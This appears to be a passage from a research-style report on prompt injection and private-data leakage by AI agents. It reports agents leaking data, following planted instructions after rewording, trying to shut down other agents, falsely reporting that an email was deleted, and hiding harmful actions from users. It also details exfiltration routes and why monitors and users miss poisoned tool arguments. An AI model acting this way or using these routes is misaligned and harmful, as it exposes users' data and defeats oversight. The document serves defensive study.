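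Sixty of the 120 sessions leaked private data. When the models copied any of the profile, they usually copied most of it, with an average of 3.25 details out of four. The leak rate fell from 66.7% with no visible rule to 60.0%, 46.7% and 26.7% as the policy became stricter. Of the 90 sessions where the model could see some rule, 40 leaked. The following counts come from the rates Dong and colleagues report for each model, with six sessions in each cell.

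| Model | No visible rule | General rule | Details named | Strictest rule | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| All models | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 60 of 120 |

The overall fall from 20 leaks to 8 comes entirely from the two DeepSeek models, which went from 12 leaks to none. The three Claude models together leaked in 8 of 18 sessions both with no visible rule and under the strictest one. A developer who tested the strict wording only on DeepSeek would have concluded that it solved the problem, while testing only on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have shown no effect.

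With six sessions in each cell, though, one different outcome changes a model's rate by 16.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the pooled rates are 48.8–80.8% with no visible rule and 14.2–44.4% under the strictest rule. These don't overlap, so the drop is probably not due to chance for this set of prompts. The results don't show what would happen with a different task or differently worded policies. Dong and colleagues warn against using them to rank the companies.

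Claude Haiku 4.5's low total calls for particular caution because the researchers could recover a set of arguments from only 14 of its 24 replies, and they checked only those arguments for leaks. It leaked data in five sessions, which is about a fifth of all its sessions but over a third of the ones they could score.

It is also unclear how many of the leaks the attack caused. Twenty of the 120 sessions had no memo, only empty fields for the personal details, and the paper doesn't report leak rates by pressure level. Some models may simply have filled in the form. The 66.7% leak rate with no visible rule is especially hard to interpret as disobedience, because the models in those sessions hadn't been told to withhold the data. The 40 leaks under a visible rule are stronger evidence that models put prohibited data into tool-call arguments, whether or not the memo persuaded them.

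The experiment also used a simplified setup rather than a working agent. The researchers put the task, policy, profile and memo into one labelled prompt, and the model replied with text in the form of a tool call. Their program captured the arguments without sending them anywhere, and all the profiles were synthetic. With only one task and one session per combination, the results show that this failure can happen but give little indication of how common it is in practice.

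Searching the arguments for exact copies can miss private data that influences a value without appearing in it. For example, a marketing service that receives the word "luxury" might learn something about a customer's income. Dong and colleagues tested for this in a second experiment with the two DeepSeek models. They varied only the customer's income ($75,000, $175,000 or $275,000), which the policy prohibited the models from using. The product tier stayed at "standard" in all 60 calls, so they found no sign that income influenced it.

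In a control where the models were allowed to choose a tier by income, each did so correctly in all 15 of its calls, so the test could have detected an effect on the tier. Comparing whole tool calls would have been misleading, because the wording of the models' free text varied between runs regardless of the customer. Almost all pairs with different incomes differed somewhere, but so did every pair with the same income.

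### Over-sharing when nobody attacks

Agents also pass on more private data than they should in ordinary work. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on tasks from fields such as healthcare, finance and recruiting, with no attacker involved. Of the benchmark's 2,150 cases, 1,150 are synthetic business tasks built around private information. For each case, a table lists which private facts each tool needs. For example, a medical symptom may go to the tool that writes the clinical record but not to the one that takes the payment.

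The agents scored between 92.23 and 97.70 out of 100 for completing the synthetic business tasks, but they still sent private facts to tools that didn't need them. Disclosure was most frequent in support tickets, where agents revealed a fact in 51.43% of the opportunities where the policy prohibited it, and in handoffs to another team, at 34.79%. Free-text fields were a recurring problem. Unlike an account number field, a ticket description accepts any text, so an agent writing a thorough description can easily include the customer's whole situation.

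*ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that 81–88% of real model tool calls contained private data the tool did not need. The share depends on how the researchers define need, which can be a matter of judgement. A weather service can work with a city instead of a street address, but it is less clear how much of a complaint a support team needs to see.

This ordinary over-sharing makes the results of Dong and colleagues more plausible, since they used their memo to request something models often do unprompted. It also makes an attack harder to identify afterwards. If models disclose prohibited information at half of their opportunities to do so in tickets, even without an attacker, an unnecessary personal detail in a ticket is weak evidence that somebody planted an instruction.

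Keeping unneeded data out of the agent's context can reduce the risk. *AirGapAgent* (2024) proposes using a separate model to select the user data that a task requires, so that the agent dealing with an outside party never receives the rest. Even if that party deceives the agent about the situation, it can obtain only the selected data. But when a task has several steps, this can't fully prevent the agent from having data in one step that it is only authorised to use in another. For example, an agent that has to write a clinical record and then take a payment needs the patient's symptoms for the record, and they may still be in its context when it fills in the payment.

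## What has been shown against deployed products?

Security researchers have extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Salesforce's Agentforce and a WhatsApp assistant by planting text that an agent later read. In most cases, they had to get past defences the vendor had already installed. These demonstrations are weak evidence of how often an attack would work, because teams publish the attempts that succeed. Several of the teams also work for companies that sell protection for AI agents, so they have a commercial reason to make flaws sound serious.

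### Data in the address of an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. It first searches them for relevant text and adds the results to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can also return emails from strangers.

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, which they named EchoLeak, that could let an outsider steal data with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could take any data in Copilot's context without the victim doing anything in particular. Researchers call this a zero-click attack.

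Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen products. In the usual version, the data leaves in the address of a link that the user has to click. If the address is for an image instead, no click is needed, because the user's software requests the image automatically. *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's account of a later attack on ChatGPT, classes EchoLeak as a leak that happens when the user's screen displays content the attacker chose. Copilot could therefore leak the data just by displaying an answer, which it was permitted to do, and did not need a tool for sending anything.

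*EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, describes a chain of bypasses that got past Microsoft's existing defences, which included a classifier for injected instructions and the removal of links from Copilot's answers. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's official description of the flaw is one sentence long and does not explain what the company changed.

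Salesforce was more specific about its fix for ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and anyone can fill it in. Noma hid instructions in a form submission, which went into the customer database. When an employee later had an agent process the submission, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden one (The Hacker News, 2025). It looked up sensitive information about other potential customers and sent it out in a request for an image. Since the agent also did what the employee asked, a finished task would not have shown that the data was safe.

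Salesforce restricted which web addresses its pages could load content from, but the list of allowed addresses still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma could therefore receive the data at an address the policy allowed. By 8 September 2025, Salesforce had secured the domain again and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4.

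This fix blocks the route for sending data out, but it doesn't stop an agent from treating a stranger's form submission as an instruction. Salesforce called prompt injection a "complex and evolving area". Users were also advised to check their existing records for unusual submissions. Instructions planted before the fix could still be in the database.

### Requests from OpenAI's own servers

The ChatGPT attack, which Radware named ShadowLeak, sent data out by a different route. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so its sources include their inbox.

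In Radware's demonstration, the attacker controlled one email, whose layout could hide its instructions from a human reader. The user asked Deep Research to look through the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email and a genuine message from the personnel department. It took the employee's name and address from the genuine message, put them into a URL on the researchers' server, and opened that URL with its browsing tool. The user saw no sign of the request and did not have to approve it.

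The data leaves by the same route as in Rall and colleagues' attack on their simple agent, but this target is a commercial product with safety restrictions. Those restrictions stopped Radware's first attempts, which the agent recognised as malicious. The final version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but Radware doesn't say how many it ran. That rate is for an attack Radware had already refined against this particular agent.

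EchoLeak sent data out from the user's device, while ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers and network could not have seen ShadowLeak's request. Radware also found that OpenAI restricted the domains from which images could load, but found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. An attacker who could not use an image to send data out could therefore still use the browsing tool.

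Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI confirmed that it had received the report and said it was continually improving its safeguards, but did not describe the fix. Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expects the same kind of attack to work through other connected sources, such as shared files, calendar invitations and code repositories.

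### More ways out of Copilot

Researchers kept finding leaks in Microsoft's Copilot assistants after the EchoLeak patch. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which chained three bugs and put data in a user's inbox, OneDrive and SharePoint at risk. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attack required one click from the victim. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious links and false entries in the assistant's persistent memory. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

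*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) then disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks. In all three attacks, the attacker sent an email that the user never had to open. When the user later made an ordinary request, Copilot retrieved the email while searching for relevant text. Copilot could read the user's work emails, chats and files, so a request about one subject could expose data about another.

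One attack sent data out through an image address, as EchoLeak had, another through the link to a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that a documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, failed. Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026.

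*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The disclosures support part of that complaint. Well over a year after the EchoLeak patch, a stranger's email could still influence Copilot, and an image address could still carry data out. But four sets of disclosures in 18 months don't establish that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, because the number of published flaws also depends on how many people are looking, and Copilot's access to so much company data makes it an obvious target.

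### A message the user wanted to send

A vendor can restrict image addresses with little effect on ordinary users, but blocking a channel that the user also needs is harder. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated an attack in which the user's own WhatsApp message carried the stolen data out.

The demonstration used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called MCP servers supply tools to agents. The user's agent ran in the coding application Cursor and was connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to a second server that belonged to the attacker. The attacker's server offered a tool with a harmless description, and the user approved the tool. The attacker later replaced the description, and Cursor did not notify the user.

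The new description alone changed how the agent used the WhatsApp server, so the agent never had to call the attacker's tool. When the user asked the agent to send a message, it chose the correct tool but changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history to the message body. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on running that server's code. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent had legitimate access to the messages. Changing the recipient was parameter poisoning, and adding the chat history made the same call an unauthorised disclosure.

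Cursor asked the user to approve the call. The confirmation box showed the recipient only as a phone number, which someone who relies on a contact list might not recognise. The visible part of the message looked like an ordinary greeting, and the chat history was out of view. To stop the attack, the user would have had to inspect the whole message and know the correct number from memory.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version that worked without a malicious server. The attacker only had to send the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. This attack leaked contacts instead of the chat history, and the researchers found it slightly harder to get working. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. They report no success rates for either version, so the comparison rests on their impression.

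The post reports no vendor fix, and it isn't obvious which vendor would be responsible for one. The WhatsApp server sent the message the agent gave it. Cursor could have displayed the whole message and warned the user about the changed description, but neither measure would have corrected the agent's choice of recipient. Willison's worry about agents that users assemble themselves applies here.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

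An agent can also misuse its access without reading any planted text. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets its Claude model work in the user's browser. The extension had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked. It did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

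Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking", because the reading then happened silently. Unlike the email attacks, this one required the attacker to use an extension that the user had already installed.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups the Claude for Chrome finding with three others from the same ten days and argues that they share one flaw. All four did exploit an agent's access to private data, but the Claude for Chrome attack had a different cause. It used a forged click, which is an older kind of confused deputy problem found in ordinary software. Programmers can test whether a click is genuine, but they have no equivalent test for a sentence in an email. Counting this finding as a prompt injection would overstate the number of prompt injections and make them look easier to fix than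 they are.

### Agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty AI researchers try to break six agents over two weeks in February 2026, whereas most product disclosures describe one attack that researchers prepared in advance. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. They had email accounts, files, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

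The agents often helped people who were not their owners. In one case, a researcher told an agent that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. When the researcher asked, it also provided the full text of nine.

Another agent managed the mailbox of an invented person whose emails contained a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with nothing removed. Alizadeh and colleagues had found a similar pattern with passwords in their simulated bank.

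In these two cases, the researchers asked the agent directly in conversation. Only one of the successful attacks closely resembled a behavioural control attack through outside content. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, stored as a web document that the researcher could edit. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added instructions to the document and asked the agent to read it and act on it.

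The agent refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, and the agent eventually complied in every case. It tried to get other agents to shut down, sent unauthorised emails, and removed people from the server. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked. Because rewording always worked in the end, the refusal rate overstates the agent's resistance to a persistent attacker. However, the researcher was talking to the agent and could see each refusal, which an attacker who sends a single email cannot do.

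Other attempts failed. An agent refused to pass on harmful instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, and did not treat fake configuration commands as authoritative. The two Claude agents rejected an email in which a researcher, posing as their owner, claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their reasoning was weak, though, because they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the email said was compromised.

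The agents' reports were not always reliable. One agent said it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. The agent had only reset its local email software, and had lost its access to the account by doing so.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen. They did not try to estimate how often, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels, and gave the agents unrestricted command access. Following the recommendations would have prevented several of the conversations. The agents that disclosed the emails and followed the planted document all ran on Kimi K2.5, so those results may not apply to the Claude agents, although those agents also carried out many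 requests from people other than their owner.

### Criminal and commercial use

There is much less public evidence that criminals have stolen data in this way than that they could. In the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record for EchoLeak, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment three days after the flaw became public, so it can't rule out later attempts, though Microsoft had already patched its systems. Radware did not see anyone exploiting ShadowLeak, and Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak.

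These statements are only partly reassuring. The ShadowLeak requests left from OpenAI's servers, not from the customer networks that a security company can see. OpenAI was in a better position to search for earlier attacks, but it did not mention any such search in its statement to The Record. An attack that leaves no trace on the victim's computer could also go unreported because the victim never learns of it.

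Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Tool development is not evidence of a confirmed theft, and first-hand figures for victims or losses are hard to find.

One case outside research involved a company rather than criminals. In December 2026, a developer in China reported that ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud through its official command-line tool had returned instructions for the AI agent running them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the response requested the computer's login name, its public network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and tools. The developer's queries needed none of this.

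Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the responses. It said they were a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an unusually high rate of requests. The company did not explain why a single request could produce the same response, as the developer had found. The developer noticed the instructions and sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent supplied the data. The company has said it will stop returning such measures as prompts and will use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use.

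A list of trusted services would not have caught this, because the response came from the service the developer had chosen to use. Alibaba Cloud had the authority to answer or refuse a query about the developer's cloud account, but not to decide what the agent should disclose from the developer's computer.

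## Why do these actions look routine to monitors and users?

A tool call with an attacker-chosen value can pass every ordinary check, because those checks rarely verify that value. Suppose the assistant pays the October invoice to an attacker's account. The permission system confirms that the assistant may make payments, and the schema check confirms that the request has the right form. A traffic monitor records a payment after an invoice lookup, and the user reads that the assistant has paid the invoice. All of this is accurate, but nobody has compared the account number with the one in the supplier's record.

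### Permissions and schemas

A permission system checks whether an identity has the right to take an action. The assistant uses the user's credentials, and the user has allowed it to make payments, so the payment goes through. To detect the attack, the system would need a record of where each argument came from and what the user authorised for this task, and a general right to make payments doesn't include that information.

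A tool's schema lists the arguments it accepts and their types. A schema check would reject a payment with no recipient, or with a word where the amount should be. But an attacker's account number passes because it is a real one. *CounterSteer* (2026) lists such parameter manipulation separately from attacks in which the attacker chooses the tool. The schema check has even less to test in a free-text field, such as the payment's message. To catch these manipulations, the check would need the correct account number from the supplier's record and a rule about which data the supplier may receive.

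### The traffic monitor

A traffic monitor records which tools an agent calls, in what order, and perhaps how much data comes back. This can expose attacks that add unusual steps. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. The agent's tools allow this, but it is not typical and may mean that an attacker is removing traces.

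Parameter poisoning leaves the order of the calls unchanged. Even an attack that adds a call may use a tool the task also needs. *DefenseComposer* (2026) points out that a file update the user requested and a file change the attacker wanted both involve calling a tool that can modify data. To tell them apart, a monitor needs to see at least the arguments, and often the tool results the agent read beforehand.

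Many monitors may not have this information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used standard for recording what software does, recommends logging the name of each tool an agent calls. It makes logging the arguments and results optional and warns that they may contain sensitive information. It also advises against recording a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read user data. A company that keeps these defaults could tell from its agent logs that the assistant made a payment, but would have to ask the payment service who received it.

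### The user and the final answer

An attack is concealed when the agent's final answer to the user shows no sign of it. This can happen without any effort by the attacker, because the final answer normally reports on the task the user set. If the agent has treated the attacker's account number as the supplier's, it will report an ordinary payment. The same model writes the answer and makes the tool calls, so the answer is not an independent check on them.

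An attack can succeed without concealment, but if the agent's answer mentions an unfamiliar recipient, the user may still have time to call the bank. Concealment applies only to the answer, so the agent's log may show the attacker's account number in full.

Users who do have a log often miss errors in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology company an agent whose interface displayed its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, participants working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at comparing aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed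 it, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then designed an interface showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is worrying because in parameter poisoning the process is reasonable except for one value. The errors in this research were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, and the groups were small.

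Few people read the whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who said they oversee agents by spot-checking and heuristic judgement. *HANSEL* (2026) notes that when an interface shows source pages and the log separately, users have to work out how one led to the other. To catch the poisoned payment, a user would need to see the account number the assistant paid, the email that supplied that number, and the number in the supplier's record, preferably side by side.

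*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users notice actual attacks. Its 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, an email assistant sent private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

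Just 8.6% of participants noticed anything when the only warning was a disclaimer at the start. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task. Across the study, 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although about three-quarters had said beforehand they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

The comparison between warnings is less certain than the low overall rate. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. In groups of 60, the gap between 20% and 25% is three people. Several of the attacks changed the agent's advice, such as its ranking of job candidates, rather than making it take a hidden action. Participants might have been more careful with their own money or email.

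### Zavrak's test of metadata and content

Software can read a log more thoroughly than most users will. Zavrak (2026) tested how much reading the contents of tool calls helps a detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The detector had to classify each session, which was one agent run with all its tool calls, as normal or attacked.

One version of the detector received only metadata: the tool names, the length of each response, and a hash of the arguments (a number that identifies a text without conveying its meaning). The other received sentence embeddings of the arguments and responses, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, drawn from 80 tasks such as managing files or a calendar. The attacks altered the arguments, the tools' responses or, in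 82% of cases, both.

Zavrak mainly reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each session a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more normal sessions. Plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of normal sessions flagged, at every possible threshold, gives the curve. The area under it has a simple interpretation:

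AUROC = P(a random attacked session scores higher than a random normal one)

A tie between an attacked session and a normal one counts as half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attacked session above every normal one has an AUROC of 1.

The detector scored 0.640 with metadata alone, so it would rank the attacked session higher in about 64 of 100 random pairs. The same type of neural network scored 0.917 with the content. Four neural designs scored 0.891 to 0.917 on content, including one that ignored the links between calls. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.975. Access to the text therefore mattered much more than the choice of model, although the metadata score varied considerably over three runs (standard deviation 0.106).

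These scores are for tasks that did not appear in the training data. Researchers often shuffle all the sessions and split them at random instead, which puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. Zavrak compared the two methods using one of the neural designs:

| What the detector received | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.640 | 0.898 |
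| Arguments and responses | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The random split inflated the metadata score because different tasks use different tools. A detector can learn which combinations of tools usually came with an attack in the training data, and then recognise the same tasks in the test. This helps little with detecting an attack on a new task. The content score rose less, which suggests that it depended less on memorised tasks. The scores on unseen tasks are more relevant to a company whose users keep giving agents new kinds of work.

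The content detector was least effective against the kind of attack closest to parameter poisoning, in which only the arguments change. In one run, it caught 36.8% of 57 such sessions, compared with 81.8% of sessions in which only the responses had changed and 86.9% of those in which both had. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, may change the embedding no more than normal variation does. The same probably applies to account numbers, since a general-purpose embedding represents different ones in much the same way. To detect a changed account number, a monitor needs data on where the number came from or what it should have been.

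The results were also weaker on a second dataset, ATBench, where sessions were shorter, attacks were subtler and the best AUROC was 0.784. A combined dataset gave an AUROC of 0.986, but some of its normal sessions came from a separate source, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the source.

RAS-Eval has a similar weakness. All its attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while its normal sessions came from eight. A content detector might therefore have learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but could not rule out that content could. The detectors also needed labelled examples of attacks. Training them first on normal sessions, which are much easier to collect, gave no consistent advantage.

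### When attacks are rare

AUROC compares one attacked session with one normal session, so it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes this ranking view from a deployment view, in which the detector must allow or block each input without stopping too much legitimate work. The rarity of attacks matters a great deal in the deployment view.

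Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are attacked. A detector catches 90% of the attacked sessions and flags 1% of the rest:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The company gets about 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them are real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, staff will spend about 84 hours finding nine attacks and still miss the tenth. A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all ten attacks adds only one real alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 normal sessions.

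People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson thought a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if too few of them were real.

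Zavrak's XGBoost detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. At those rates, the same 100,000 sessions would produce about 7,100 alerts, of which roughly one in 770 would be a real attack. The detector was not tuned for a low false-alarm rate, so a higher threshold would produce fewer alerts but miss more attacks.

The 10 attacked sessions are an assumption, and reliable data on the true rate are hard to find. With 1,000 attacked sessions instead, the detector in the example would raise about 1,890 alerts, 900 of them real. A company might therefore get a larger share of real alerts by monitoring only the sessions where an agent both reads outside text and can take damaging actions, provided that attacks are more common there.

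### The case for fuller records, and their cost

Recording a tool call's full arguments and the source of each value can make detection and review easier. If an alert is labelled only "unusual session", a reviewer has to read the whole log. If it shows that the account number came from an email and differs from the supplier's record, the reviewer can see the problem almost immediately.

Sequeira and Iqbal's system, Agent-Sentry, records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. It compares these patterns with those of earlier legitimate runs, then checks doubtful calls against a list of known values and, if necessary, with a language model. In tests on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of benign runs. This is good evidence that an argument's source provides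 information that tool names and formats lack. But stopping 5% of benign runs would interrupt about 5,000 of the 100,000 sessions above.

The provenance records can also be wrong, because the agent itself reports where each value came from and planted text could mislead it into reporting the wrong source. Sequeira and Iqbal therefore don't fully trust these reports. They also exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, because the request doesn't specify which one to pay.

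A monitor that stores arguments and responses also creates a privacy risk, because it keeps a second copy of the emails, bank records and other private data that the agent handles, and that copy needs protection too. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping such content in separate storage with its own access controls. Where a company can't inspect content at all, Zavrak says that metadata-only detection may be the only option, despite its AUROC of 0.64.

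Monitors also differ in when they run. Zavrak's detector runs after the session ends, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop a payment. A check during the session can prevent harm but makes the user wait. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a check on tool results as unusable in an interactive agent if it adds seconds to every call.

False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor blocks the agent instead of alerting a reviewer. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms from 15 detectors that scan tool results for planted instructions. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, so every flag was a false alarm. Some detectors flagged nothing, while the worst flagged 78.5% of the results, and 93.1% on a second benchmark that simulates customer service.

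A detector called PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because a task can involve several results and one flag blocks the task. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that some detectors also scored ordinary security-related text as almost certainly malicious, even though it contained no attempt to override the model's instructions.

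Liu set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark whose format matched its training data, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and every injection in the customer service benchmark. Liu treats these rates as upper bounds because the attacks were fixed, whereas an attacker could adapt to a particular detector. The rates also exclude forged invoices, which need no planted instruction.

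## How often do such attacks succeed against current models?

When people attacked 13 models in a public competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Newer models have done better on the benchmark that followed the competition. In the best result Anthropic published in September 2026, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. But when the attacker was a program trained on the test scenarios, most attempts against some of the same models succeeded. Success rates therefore depend heavily on what the attacker knows and how many tries they get.

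### The competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with support from AI companies and from government AI institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

Earlier benchmarks covered parts of this topic. InjecAgent (2024) sorted attacks on tool-using agents by type of harm, and WASP (2025) tested agents that work on web pages. Like AgentDojo, they did not require an attack to stay hidden from the user.

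The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent called tools in fields such as finance and healthcare. Another 15 involved coding agents, and in the other 8 the agent operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which the user had set an ordinary task. The participant could fill in one marked place in the outside content, such as the body of an email. The agent then had a single turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls.

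The organisers chose actions that fitted the task but always clearly harmed the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email assistants routinely mark emails as read, so this stands out much less than a bank transfer would. Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the actions matched the task, so we can't tell from the results how much a close match helps an attacker.

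### What counted as a success

Of the 41 attack scenarios, 32 used both a tool judge and a prompt judge, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. The tool judge was ordinary code that compared the agent's actions with the target action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7. One criterion was always how well the answer concealed both the planted text and the harmful action.

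Unlike AgentDojo's code checks, a prompt judge could be manipulated by an injection, so the organisers removed the injected text from its input. The researchers set the pass mark of 7 by judgement, based on earlier competitions, and did not tune it on the new data.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action, so the success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer satisfied the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's answer satisfied the judge in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its success rate of 0.5% implies that it did so in roughly 2% of attempts. Revealing a payment doesn't undo it, so the rates of harmful action are arguably more relevant for payments.

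### Differences between models

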